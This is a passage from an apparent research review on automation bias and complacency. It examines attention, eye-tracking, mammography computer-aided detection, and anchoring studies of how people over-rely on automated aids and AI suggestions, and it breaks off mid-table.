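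Expectancy explains this only in part. The alternating routine was, on average, more reliable than the constantly poor one and less reliable than the constantly good one. If people simply learned how often the routine failed and looked accordingly, the alternating group should have performed between the other two. Instead, it did much better than the two constant groups taken together. Changes in the failure rate may themselves prompt people to keep looking by reminding them that a reliable period can end. This seems plausible, but SEEV has no term for it.

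Other experiments found the gradual effect that expectancy predicts. In one, cited in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew et al., 2019), people caught more failures the less reliable the automation was, but even with poor automation they did worse than people monitoring by hand.

Real aids usually fail far less often than these did, so Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) gave people an automated monitor that failed only once. People with other tasks often missed the failure, and were more likely to miss it late in the session than early. By then they had watched the automation work without fault for some time, so they would have least expected it to fail. However, people also tire of watching for rare events without automation. A single failure also gives only one yes-or-no result per person, so the experiment is better at showing that people miss rare failures than at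 showing why.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers on simulated traffic in which pilots shared responsibility for decisions. An automated aid warned the controllers of conflicts, meaning aircraft on course to come too close together. When the aid was reliable, it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload. When it was imperfect, they detected one particular conflict less well than controllers working without it.

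The researchers also tracked the controllers' eyes. Those who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less than those who caught it. Merritt and colleagues report that two other eye-tracking studies found similar results. This is the most direct support for the attention account, because it links the error to how much people looked at the raw data, not just to the presence of an aid. But a controller who notices something odd on the radar will study it, so some of the extra looking might result from noticing the conflict. Counting only the looks before the conflict became visible would reduce this problem.

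Eye-tracking results are mixed. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, also found that controllers did significantly worse with imperfect automation, but found no differences in eye movements to the freely manoeuvring aircraft. Either the controllers neglected some other part of the display, or they looked at the right aircraft and still took in too little.

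*Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) reports a result that is harder to explain with SEEV. Ninety-six people monitored three automated displays at once, which were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. If looking follows expectancy, people should have looked most at the 70% display. Instead, they divided their attention about equally, and their detection of failures hardly varied with reliability. With three displays and other demands to handle, they may not have learned which display was the least reliable, in which case their expectancies would also have been about equal. They did catch fewer failures under high workload, as the attention account predicts.

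In the same experiment, people overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm draws attention to a particular place, but after a miss people have to find the problem unprompted, so its salience and expectancy are both low.

Competing tasks seem to change how people scan a screen. In *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation* (Cui, Sato and colleagues, 2024), people did a joystick tracking task while monitoring a system and handling communications. The researchers measured how unpredictable people's eye movements were, both in which areas they looked at and in how they moved between areas. Both measures fell when the tracking task needed more continuous monitoring. People probably settled into a narrower routine centred on the joystick task, but less random scanning does not by itself show that they neglected the system they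 were monitoring.

Merritt and colleagues cite two experiments in which placing the automated task in the middle of the screen failed to eliminate complacency, though it should have helped if the effort of moving the eyes were the main obstacle. They conclude that complacency depends on how people allocate attention and not simply on where they look. This conclusion preserves the attention account but makes it harder to test, because an experimenter can record where someone looks much more easily than what they attend to.

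### When looking less is reasonable

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missing a failure does not show that someone monitored badly. A person who rarely checks a reliable system may be checking it as often as they should, and will still miss some failures.

Skitka's gauges illustrate this, if we simplify by treating every event as a gauge event. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student had to look at least every ten seconds, or 400 times over the session, to be sure of catching everything. Without an aid, a student who did this would catch 100 events, or one for every four looks. With the aid, only six events would be unannounced, or one for every 67 looks. A student who looked every 17 seconds would catch about 59% of the unannounced events (10 ÷ 17), which is the share that students with the aid caught. That student would still look at the gauges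 about 235 times, so a 41% miss rate doesn't require gross neglect.

Whether one look every 17 seconds is too few depends on how much each look hurts performance on the joystick task. In this experiment the harm seems to have been small, since the students without an aid caught nearly every event and tracked the target about as well as the aided students. Moray and Inagaki's objection is right in principle, but the aided students don't appear to have gained anything measurable by looking less often.

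Moray and Inagaki also disliked what the word "complacent" implies about the operator. *Complacency*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their argument that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". If an aid fails once a year and gives no sign of failing, asking someone to monitor the raw data all year is a poor safeguard.

Researchers who use the term "complacency" have largely accepted Moray and Inagaki's logical point. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* acknowledges that it may be rational to favour manual tasks over the automated one, especially when the aid is highly reliable. Merritt and colleagues note that it is "somewhat circular" to infer complacency only when an error has occurred, since complacency is supposed to explain the error. The reply to Moray and Inagaki is therefore to state how often a person should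 look, measure how often they do, and call them complacent only if they look less often than that. Moray later proposed the word "eutactic" for people who monitor about as often as they should, and called those who monitor more than necessary sceptical.

In the 1960s, John Senders, an engineer and psychologist, used a theorem from signal processing to set a standard for how often someone should look at a gauge. To reconstruct a signal whose fastest component repeats W times a second, one must sample it 2W times a second. A pointer that swings back and forth at most once every 20 seconds should therefore be checked every 10 seconds. In this form, the standard depends on how the gauge behaves, not on how good the automated aid is. *On Senders's Models of Visual Sampling Behavior* suggests his models as a starting point for software that would judge whether a driver has looked at the relevant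 objects around the car, not just whether the driver seems distracted.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* also sets a standard, by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task and calculating which has the lowest. The best division was the same however reliable the automation was. This contradicts the rough calculation above, in which each look is less worthwhile when the aid is better, presumably because the model weighs looks and misses differently. When applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation incurred a higher penalty than necessary. That overall result could look like complacency, but their penalty fell over time, whereas growing complacency should have raised it.

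When a person must open each reading to see it, as in the Berlin life-support simulation, researchers can use a simpler standard and compare the readings the person opened with those needed to verify the diagnosis. This works for a diagnosis that appears at a known moment, but not for continuous watching, where people disagree about how many looks are enough.

### With nothing else to do

If other tasks draw attention away from the raw data, people with only one task should check it well. In the 1993 experiment, people who only had to monitor the system did catch nearly every failure, but they knew that failures would occur and what they would look like.

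In *Repeated Induction of Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Aviation Environment*, Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues tested people who had no such warning. Inattentional blindness means failing to notice something in plain view because one's attention is elsewhere. Sixty non-pilots each landed a simulated aircraft twice. A third of them only had to monitor automation that controlled the flight path and speed, and report any deviations. Another third steered while automation controlled the speed, and the rest controlled both. About ten seconds before touchdown on the first landing, a truck drove onto the runway. On the second, a small plane flew across it. The researchers then asked whether the participants had seen anything on or above the runway.

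| Share who missed the obstacle | First landing | Second landing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automation controlled path and speed | 85% | 45% |
| Person steered, automation controlled speed | 50% | 35% |
| Person controlled both | 75% | 70% |

On the first landing, people who only had to watch did no better than those who did all the flying. The attention account can still explain this, because the watchers' instructions competed for their attention. They had been told to watch the flight path and speed, and nobody had told them to look for trucks. In SEEV terms, the runway had high value but almost no expectancy.

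From the questions after the first landing, everyone could infer that something might appear on the runway. The people with full automation then halved their miss rate and rated the second landing as more mentally demanding and effortful than the first. The people flying by hand barely improved. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that the full-automation group had spare attention and redirected it, while the manual group had none. The second landing had a different obstacle, so some of the improvement might be because it was easier to spot, but that would not explain why only some groups improved much.

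A rival explanation is that too little work shrinks attention itself. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, argue that reducing an already manageable workload is not necessarily good. In their theory of malleable attentional resources, a person's attentional capacity falls along with the demands of the task. This would explain why people who steered for themselves noticed the truck more often than those who only watched. The theory is harder to reconcile with the near-perfect detection by people who only monitored in 1993. The second landing doesn't settle the matter, because if people's mental effort rose, Young and Stanton could say that their capacity rose with it.

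The attention account therefore gives better grounds for predicting that people with a single task will catch the failures they have reason to expect than for predicting that they will catch every failure. Lyell and Coiera's finding of automation bias in single tasks such as reading scans is still a problem for the account. One answer is that the parts of a scan compete for the reader's attention, especially if the aid has marked some of them. If that is not enough to explain the errors, something other than divided attention must cause them, such as the effort of checking or a belief that the program knows better.

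### People who expect to check less

Some people may be more inclined than others to leave an automated system unwatched. Since the early 1990s, researchers have measured this using a questionnaire with items such as "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller". Merritt and colleagues argue that these items mostly measure trust in particular technologies, some of them out of date, rather than attitudes towards monitoring. They wrote ten new items, many of which ask people to imagine being busy with several things at once.

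The researchers tested the items on 475 people recruited online, and the answers fell into two groups, one about using automation to ease a heavy workload and the other about monitoring it. They then described hypothetical situations with a high workload and varying risks, and asked respondents how often they would check the automated system. Only the monitoring items predicted how often respondents said they would check, with a correlation of .42 in absolute value. These items still improved the prediction after the researchers controlled for respondents' general trust in machines and enjoyment of multitasking.

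The result suggests that a willingness to leave automation unwatched is not the same as trust in it. But it is weak evidence about behaviour, because respondents reported both how much they valued monitoring and whether they would monitor in different parts of the same questionnaire. People who wanted to appear consistent would produce the same correlation even if they never monitored anything. Merritt and colleagues say that eye tracking would be a stronger test.

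People also monitor automation less the more they trust it, according to the review *Measurement of Trust in Automation*. Some researchers find this relationship so dependable that they use eye movements to measure trust. The relationship fits SEEV, since people who trust an aid expect to find little wrong when they check it. But researchers who measure trust by how often people look cannot then use trust to explain why people look so little.

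### Aids that help in more than one way

Newer experiments give people several layers of automation at once. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), people managed simulated air traffic with a simple aid that highlighted aircraft and a more advanced one that did more of the work for them. Correct highlighting could help them catch the advanced aid's failures. When both aids failed, people caught fewer of these failures, which suggests that they had been relying on the highlights to know where to look. A backup aid can therefore lead people to check the raw data less, which makes them less likely to catch the backup's own mistakes.

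The aids in these experiments each covered a few displays that stayed in view. An AI model that summarises a patient's record or a stack of documents changes more of SEEV's terms. The raw data are on other pages, so looking at them takes more effort, and nothing on the screen makes an omission stand out. If the model is usually right, the reader also expects to find few errors. SEEV therefore predicts even less checking than with a gauge on the same screen. But people reading a summary often have no second task, which makes the attention account hard to distinguish from the effort account.

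## On-screen marks that steer the eye

Some aids put marks on or beside the raw data, such as a box on an X-ray or an arrow pointing to a target. These marks may help explain why automation bias occurs even when people are doing only one task, such as reading scans.

Marks can cause errors in several ways. A bright box draws the eye, an effect psychologists call attentional capture. In the SEEV model, the box makes its location more salient and also raises expectancy there, because the viewer has learned that boxes often contain something. Boxes can also end a search early. Few people examine every part of a large image closely, so they have to decide when to stop, and someone who has inspected every box may feel finished. Finally, if an aid usually marks suspicious areas, a faint shadow outside the boxes seems more likely to be harmless, even to someone looking straight at it.

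### Targets that nothing points to

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, asked 16 people, half of them military, to search a virtual landscape for tanks, soldiers and land mines. The landscape surrounded the participants, who wore glasses that simulated a helmet display. For half of the targets, an arrow pointed the way and became an aiming mark when the target came into view. The landscape sometimes also contained a nuclear device, and participants had instructions to prioritize reporting it over anything else.

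The arrow helped people find the ordinary targets but drew their attention away from the nuclear device, an effect the researchers call cognitive tunnelling. Participants noticed the device more often when the symbols stayed lined up with the landscape as they turned their heads than when the symbols stayed in one place on the display. Some participants would probably have missed the device even without the arrow, because they detected expected targets more often than unexpected ones regardless of priority.

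Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, found the same kind of tunnelling, which depended on how reliable the cues were. Attentional capture alone would not predict this, because an unreliable cue stands out as much as a reliable one. People must also be responding to what they have learned about the cue.

The most helpful cues may also be the most misleading. In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 56 people looked for one object among 48 in a room, using several kinds of cue on a head-mounted display. The most effective cue was also the one that people most often followed blindly when it was wrong. In her dissertation, *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, Warden (2024) again found that people followed wrong cues, but only a trend towards missing an important target that had no cue.

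Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) used eye tracking to measure how much of an image people searched. In two experiments, 47 people without medical training looked for a target hidden in visual noise. For some, a simulated detection aid marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors. In the first experiment, the marks showed where a target might be. People with the marks did better overall, but they missed unmarked targets more often than people without marks missed equivalent ones. In the second experiment, the marks were meant to help people identify objects rather than find them, and they produced no reliable benefit or cost. People with the aid searched less of the image in both experiments, so searching less did not always mean missing more.

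Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found a similar trade-off when people searched mammograms (breast X-rays) for rare masses. A prompt in the right place reduced misses, but people were more likely to misjudge a mass outside the prompt.

### Cancers the tool left unmarked

In British breast screening, specialists called readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Around 2000, some readers began to use computer-aided detection, software that marks possibly abnormal areas. The manufacturer of one such tool, ImageChecker, intended it only to alert readers to areas they might overlook, leaving them to judge whether a marked area was suspicious. Earlier evaluations found that it marked about 90% of cancers but also averaged two marks per case, so many of its marks were false.

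A trial with 50 readers and 180 cases found that ImageChecker made no significant difference to readers' average performance. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied what readers did when the tool was wrong. Their 60 cases included 30 cancers, 20 of which the tool had missed. It had put no marks on nine of these and marked only the wrong places on the other 11. Twenty readers from the trial judged the cases with the tool's output. They recalled so few of the cancers that the researchers showed the same cases to 19 other readers without the tool, to check whether the cases were just difficult.

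| Correct decisions | With the tool | Without the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers marked in the right place (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Normal cases with marks (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Normal cases with no marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

The difficulty of the cases explains only part of the result. Six experienced readers later reviewed the 30 cancers, and the researchers concluded from their comments that six were probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding those six cancers, readers with the tool recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers, and readers without it recalled 54%. For cancers marked in the wrong place, the figures were 55% and 67%. For correctly marked cancers, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so there is no sign that the tool helped even when it was right.

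The researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The group with the tool included 12 radiologists and the other group six. The original trial classed radiologists as more highly qualified, so a difference in qualifications would probably have favoured the group with the tool. Other differences between the groups could have contributed to the gap.

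Attentional capture probably explains little of this gap. The tool's marks appeared on a paper printout, separate from the films on the lit viewer, and readers were told to study the films in the normal way before looking at the marks. If they did, the marks could not have drawn their eyes away during that first look. A printout with no marks could still have reassured them, either as they finished searching or as they decided what to do about something they had seen.

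That reassurance had some basis. About a third of the cases in the original trial were cancers, but an unmarked case had only a one-in-twelve to one-in-four chance of being one. Each of the trial's three sets of 60 cases had one or two cancers among the unmarked cases, along with 6 to 11 normal cases. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, or one in three. Nobody told the readers about the change, and of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial. Five said its prompts were more useful than before, because fewer of them were distracting.

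The rate of misses was so high that the experiment is a poor guide to how often these errors occur in clinics. But unmarked cases may also have reassured readers in the original trial. With the tool, they made better decisions on normal cases they had been unsure about without it, and Alberdi and colleagues suggest that they read the absence of marks as a sign that the case was normal.

### Three routes to a missed cancer

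Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) later proposed, in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, three ways a tool like this could lead a reader to miss a cancer. They present these as plausible conjectures and do not claim the list is complete.

Reduced search means the reader stops before examining everything relevant. This may happen because they have learned that unmarked films are usually normal. But it can also happen without any reliance on the tool, because readers tend to work out why each mark is there, and doing this for many false marks takes time and attention they could have spent on the rest of the film.

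In explicit diagnostic misuse, the reader sees the abnormality but gives the tool's output more weight than its designers intended. For example, the reader may decide to recall the woman, then reverse the decision because the tool did not mark the suspicious area. The trial's screening procedure prohibited this, so readers who did it could in principle recognise that they were breaking a rule.

The remaining route is that readers raise their diagnostic threshold, perhaps without noticing. A cautious reader without the tool might recall a woman because of a moderately suspicious spot, but with the tool might wait to see whether it marks the spot. Readers may also have a practical reason to be stricter. If the marks lead them to recall more women, including some who are healthy, they may have to recall fewer women with unmarked films to keep the total manageable. In signal detection theory,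 a mathematical account of such judgements, this is a change in the threshold for acting, not in the ability to tell cancers from normal tissue.

The results from 2004 are consistent with all three routes. Readers with the tool recalled 21% of unmarked cancers, compared with 46% without it, and 6% of unmarked normal cases, compared with 12%. Readers could produce this pattern either by finding fewer suspicious spots or by finding as many but dismissing more of them. The difference matters for prevention. A clinic could require readers to record a provisional decision before seeing the marks, but Alberdi and colleagues point out that this would not help if the main problem were a raised threshold, and the extra step could add to the time pressure that cuts searches short.

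#### Errors despite mistrust

The tool seemed to affect readers' decisions even when they said they mistrusted it. A person can distrust an aid's alerts and still rely on the absence of alerts. ImageChecker marked most normal cases, so readers had good reason to doubt its marks. An unmarked film was therefore unusual and more likely than average to be normal. Researchers who study warning systems call acting on a warning "compliance" and taking no action because there is no warning "reliance". Omission errors come from too much reliance, and distrusting the marks does little to prevent them.

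General trust in the machine therefore cannot explain all omission errors. A questionnaire that asks readers how much they trust the tool might combine their low trust in its marks with their high trust in the absence of marks, and so fail to predict who will miss an unmarked cancer. But a narrower version of the trust explanation still works, in which people act on what they have learned to expect from each kind of output.

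Alberdi and colleagues also suggest that people may rely on a tool they distrust when they are very uncertain and have nothing better to consult. They report evidence of this from cases where the cancer was hard to detect. A reader unsure whether a faint shadow matters may follow the tool's advice without thinking it especially accurate.

### Eye movements on AI-marked images

Eye tracking can help separate reduced search from the other two routes. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eye movements of 12 radiologists as they read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. The radiologists read the images with and without an AI system that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

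With the AI, readers' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and they looked at the lesion for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. Their gaze did not reach the lesion reliably sooner. They also got better at telling cancers from normal cases, scoring 0.97 instead of 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The researchers consider this a more efficient search, which is fair as long as the AI is usually right. But the narrower search would also make readers less likely to find a cancer that the AI had missed.

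The share of cancers in the test set may also have affected how the radiologists searched. In an editorial reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe put the prevalence of breast cancer among people screened in North America at about 0.4% and noted that people miss more cancers when cancer is rarer.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) directly tested how an AI's mistakes affect readers. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later. The AI had missed 14 cancers. The median reader recalled 71% of these without AI and 39% with it.

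The readers' eye movements changed much less. On the cancers that the AI missed, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without, a drop of about 6%. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain so many extra misses by itself, though a fixation rate doesn't show whether a reader looked at the cancer. The abstract also reports slightly shorter fixations on normal cases that the AI had wrongly marked, but AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an account of the full paper, attributes the same figures to the missed cancers. The AI's correct suggestions did not change how readers fixated, according to a passage quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

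Readers also correctly cleared more of the normal cases that the AI had wrongly marked, 39% with AI and 21% without. If they had simply followed the marks, they should have cleared fewer. The scores beside the marks may have reassured them. In one normal case, the AI marked three regions but scored them only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and the number of readers who picked out a suspicious area fell from six without AI to two with it. The reading with AI always came second, so readers may also have recalled fewer women in that round for reasons unrelated to the AI. That would also have lowered their score on the cancers the AI missed, so some of the 32-point drop may not be automation bias.

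In a smaller experiment on chest X-rays, boxes seemed to widen the search. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, 2026) showed three radiologists 180 images, 120 of which contained a single lesion. When a box correctly marked the lesion, the radiologists looked at it 1.3 seconds sooner than without a box, as attentional capture predicts. But they also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image, and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. The session with boxes always came first, so the radiologists may have been quicker without boxes because they had practised or remembered some of the images. The gaze analysis also left out images with a missing or misplaced box.

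Even so, the three radiologists differed on the 12 images that contained a lesion but had no box. Two did at least as well on these in the session with boxes as in the one without. The third got only two right, compared with eight in the session without boxes. This radiologist was also much the fastest on the correctly boxed images, taking a median of 5.2 seconds, compared with 14.6 and 13.2 for the other two. But the same radiologist was just as hurried without boxes, at 4.4 seconds, and covered slightly less of the lungs, so haste alone doesn't explain the six extra errors. The radiologist may have taken the absence of a box to mean that the lungs were clear.

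## Letting the recommendation replace the evidence

The "heuristic replacement" in Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' definition of automation bias could mean full heuristic substitution, in which the person adopts the recommendation and their own evidence plays no part in the answer. It could also mean anchoring, in which the person starts from the recommendation and uses the evidence, but gives it too little weight.

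A student in Skitka's simulator could press the wrong button either because they anchored on the automated message or because they let it fully replace the evidence. Strengthening the contrary evidence would distinguish the two, since only an anchored student would become more likely to resist the message.

### Answering an easier question

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick proposed in *Representativeness Revisited* (2002) that many mental shortcuts work by "attribute substitution". A person trying to judge one property instead judges a related one that comes to mind more easily, without noticing the swap. For example, Kahneman says in his Nobel lecture that someone asked what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year may answer according to how easily examples come to mind.

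The lecture also describes a strict test of the idea. One group read a personality sketch of a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., and ranked nine fields of study by how closely he resembled a typical student in each. Another group ranked the fields by how many students they had. Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky had written the sketch to fit the smaller fields, so the two rankings ran in roughly opposite directions (a correlation of −.65). A third group, of psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying each. They were told that the sketch came from personality tests of doubtful validity, taken when Tom was in high school, so they should have relied mostly on the size of the fields. But their rankings matched the resemblance rankings almost perfectly (a correlation of .97).

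An automated aid seems well suited to producing this kind of swap, because reading a fire message takes a glance, while deciding whether an engine is on fire means reading several indicators. Attribute substitution could also explain why Skitka's students followed the aid against gauges they knew to be accurate. Someone who answers directly from the message never asks how reliable it is, just as the psychology students did not act on their reasons to doubt the sketch. This can't be the full explanation, though, because the students in Skitka's study who thought the aid less reliable tended to rely on it less.

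Reliance on aids also may not fit the definition of attribute substitution. Kahneman notes that attribute substitution excludes anchoring, which makes a particular value of the property being judged come to mind more easily. An aid's message has the same effect, since "engine fire" is a possible answer to the question the pilot has to settle. Even if the pilot has swapped a question about the engine for one about the display, the case differs from those Kahneman describes. His respondents didn't notice that they were answering a different question, and he says that people who do notice correct the answer or abandon it. A pilot who acts on a fire message presumably knows where the answer came from. So "heuristic substitution" is a reasonable name for what people do with aids, but the evidence for attribute substitution in general doesn't automatically apply to this behavior.

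### Measuring the pull of a number

People who are first asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 2,000 miles give larger estimates of its length than people first asked about 70 miles. *What have I just done?*, a paper on anchoring and people's judgements of their own recent behaviour, takes this example from the work of Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman.

Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, set out a way to measure the effect. A calibration group first estimates a set of quantities without any anchor. The experimenters then choose a low anchor and a high one, at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates, and ask other people whether the true value is above or below one of the anchors before they make their own estimate. The anchoring index compares how far the estimates moved with how far apart the anchors were:

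anchoring index = (typical estimate after the high anchor − typical estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose an AI suggests 40 to some people and 80 to others, and their typical estimates are 52 and 68. The index is (68 − 52) ÷ (80 − 40) = 16 ÷ 40 = 0.4. An index of 0 would mean the suggestion made no difference, and an index of 1 would mean the estimates differed by as much as the suggestions did, as they would under full substitution.

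An index between 0 and 1 doesn't show that each person was partly influenced. If unaided people answer 60, averages of 52 and 68 after suggestions of 40 and 80 could arise because everyone moved 40% of the way towards the suggestion, or because 40% of people copied it and the rest ignored it. Using medians would give the second group an index of 0, because most of its members answered 60 whatever the AI suggested. Telling anchoring from substitution requires checking whether individual answers match the AI's number or fall between it and the unaided answer.

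### Why anchors work

One theory is that people start from the anchor, adjust away from it, and stop too early. Someone who thinks the Mississippi could be anywhere from 1,000 to 3,000 miles long would adjust upward from an anchor of 70 miles and stop soon after 1,000, but would hardly move from an anchor of 2,000. Adjusting takes effort, so people should adjust further when they have more time. In one version, people sensibly stop early, giving up a little accuracy to save time, much as in the choice version of the effort account.

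The other main theory, selective accessibility, is that an anchor changes which evidence comes to mind. Considering whether the river is longer than 2,000 miles brings up facts that suggest a long river, such as how much of the country it crosses, and these are still in mind when the person makes an estimate. Similarly, a pathologist who sees an AI's estimate that 70% of the cells on a slide are tumour cells might look for dense clusters of them. On this theory, extra time helps only if the person uses it to think of reasons the anchor might be wrong. Someone who uses it to find more evidence that fits the anchor could end up closer to it.

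### More time to disagree with an AI

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested whether people with more time move further from an AI's prediction. They recruited 47 people online to predict whether students would pass a class, based on ten facts about each student, such as past failures, absences and weekly hours of study. The participants practised on 15 students, seeing the correct answer and the AI's prediction after each attempt. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate, which was true of the practice cases but not of the cases that followed.

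In the test, participants saw the AI's prediction along with the facts about 36 more students, and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. In eight cases, the researchers reversed a correct prediction of medium difficulty. Participants disagreed with 48% of these false predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with only about 10% of the other predictions, so the facts about the students clearly influenced their answers. The group as a whole therefore didn't always let the prediction replace the evidence, though some participants may have copied the AI in some cases.

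Rastogi and colleagues interpret the effect of time as evidence of insufficient adjustment. A simpler explanation is that people need time to read ten facts. People given only 10 seconds would probably make more mistakes without an AI too, but the experiment had no unaided group with which to measure how many. The statistical evidence is also fairly weak. Disagreement rose by about one percentage point per second, with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 1.8 points.

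The second experiment, with 479 people, did have an unaided group. The researchers trained the AI on seven facts and showed participants three more, so participants knew something the AI did not. They also grouped the 40 test cases by the AI's confidence. The most informative cases are those where the AI was wrong and had low confidence, because unaided people did fairly well on them.

| Group | Time on these cases | Correct when the AI was wrong |
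| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI, same time for every case | about 18 seconds | 36.4% |
| AI, time set at random | 10 or 25 seconds | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when its confidence was low | 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| AI, more time when its confidence was low, with confidence shown | 25 seconds | 43.8% |

People who saw the AI's wrong prediction did about 24 percentage points worse than unaided people who had the same 25 seconds. This is much better evidence of the AI's influence than the first experiment provides. But extra time alone barely helped, which fits poorly with the first experiment and with the idea that people simply need longer to adjust. The group that also saw whether the AI's confidence was high or low did somewhat better. People have good reason to discount a prediction they are told is uncertain, so this improvement doesn't show that they overcame an anchor.

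Overall accuracy was about 61% to 62% in all the human groups. The AI's help on the cases it got right offset the harm on the cases it got wrong.

#### Is following the AI a bias?

Rastogi and colleagues also offer a formula for separating anchoring from other biases. It is a modified version of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on new evidence:

odds of passing = (facts about the student)^α × (AI's prediction)^β × (prior belief)^γ

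Each bracket is a ratio measuring how strongly that source favours "pass" over "fail". A rational person has α = β = γ = 1. In anchoring, β is greater than 1, so the person gives the AI's prediction too much weight. In confirmation bias, γ is greater than 1, so the person gives their prior belief too much weight. Selective accessibility distorts α, because the person uses only some of the facts.

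Suppose the facts about a student favour failing by 3 to 1, the person judging has no prior leaning, and the AI predicts a pass. The AI was right on about 66.5% of new students, so its prediction favours passing by roughly 2 to 1. Combining the two gives odds of passing of 2/3, so a rational person should predict a fail. An anchored person with β = 2 squares the AI's ratio, gets odds of 4/3, and predicts a pass.

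However, someone who believes the researchers' accuracy figure of 85% should treat the AI's prediction as favouring a pass by 5.7 to 1, which gives odds of 1.9 and a prediction of a pass with β = 1. Rastogi and colleagues measured anchoring by how often people agreed with the AI, but people could agree either because they overweight the AI or because they weight it correctly given a false belief about its accuracy. The researchers deliberately inflated the accuracy figure to encourage anchoring, which also gave participants a good reason to defer.

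### Pathologists and tumour cells

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured automation bias and anchoring separately in the same set of judgements. Their participants were 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with estimates from a real AI model, which were very accurate for about half of the images and substantially wrong for the rest. A 10-second countdown added time pressure on half of the images in each round.

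The researchers counted a case of automation bias when an expert's unaided estimate was on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, the level that one kind of DNA test requires, but the AI's estimate and the expert's final estimate were both on the wrong side. They measured anchoring by how far the experts' estimates moved towards the AI's, regardless of whether they crossed the 25% threshold or whether the AI was right. A statistical model expressed each final estimate as a mixture of the expert's first estimate and the AI's.

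Automation bias occurred in 38 of 560 aided judgements, or about 7%. The model gave the expert's own estimate a weight of 0.55 and the AI's a weight of 0.44. With these weights, an expert who first estimated 30% and then saw an AI estimate of 10% would end at about 21%, on the wrong side of the threshold if the truth was 30%. An expert who first estimated 40% and then saw an AI estimate of 20% would end at about 31%, still on the correct side. The AI would shift both estimates by about 9 points, but only the first shift would count as automation bias.

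So the study separates two outcomes rather than two mental processes. The 38 cases could include both experts who moved partway towards the AI's estimate and experts who copied it. Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring as a facet of automation bias.

The 7% is a share of all 560 judgements, including those where the AI was on the correct side of 25% and so could not have led an expert to the wrong side. It therefore doesn't measure how often experts gave way when the AI was wrong. In another 29 cases, the AI led an expert from the wrong side to the correct one. By this count it did slightly more harm than good, even though it brought estimates closer to the true percentage on average. Experts also vary from one viewing to the next, so some would probably have crossed the threshold without seeing any AI estimate. A group that judged the images twice unaided would have shown how many.

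#### Was a weight of 0.44 too much?

Any movement towards an irrelevant anchor is a mistake, but an AI's estimate is evidence, and moving about halfway towards it can be reasonable if the adviser is roughly as good as oneself. Rosbach and colleagues point out that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice. These experts were therefore more willing than usual to use it, but that doesn't make 0.44 excessive.

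How the weight changed with the quality of the advice is a better indication of bias. The experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. They evidently did not copy the AI regardless of what they saw, but they still gave some weight to its worse estimates. The comparison probably exaggerates their ability to tell good advice from bad. When the AI was closer to the truth, the expert's first estimate was often poor, and a fresh look at the image might have moved the expert towards the truth, and so towards the AI, without any influence from it.

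#### Time pressure, experience and confidence

| | No countdown | Countdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on the expert's own first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
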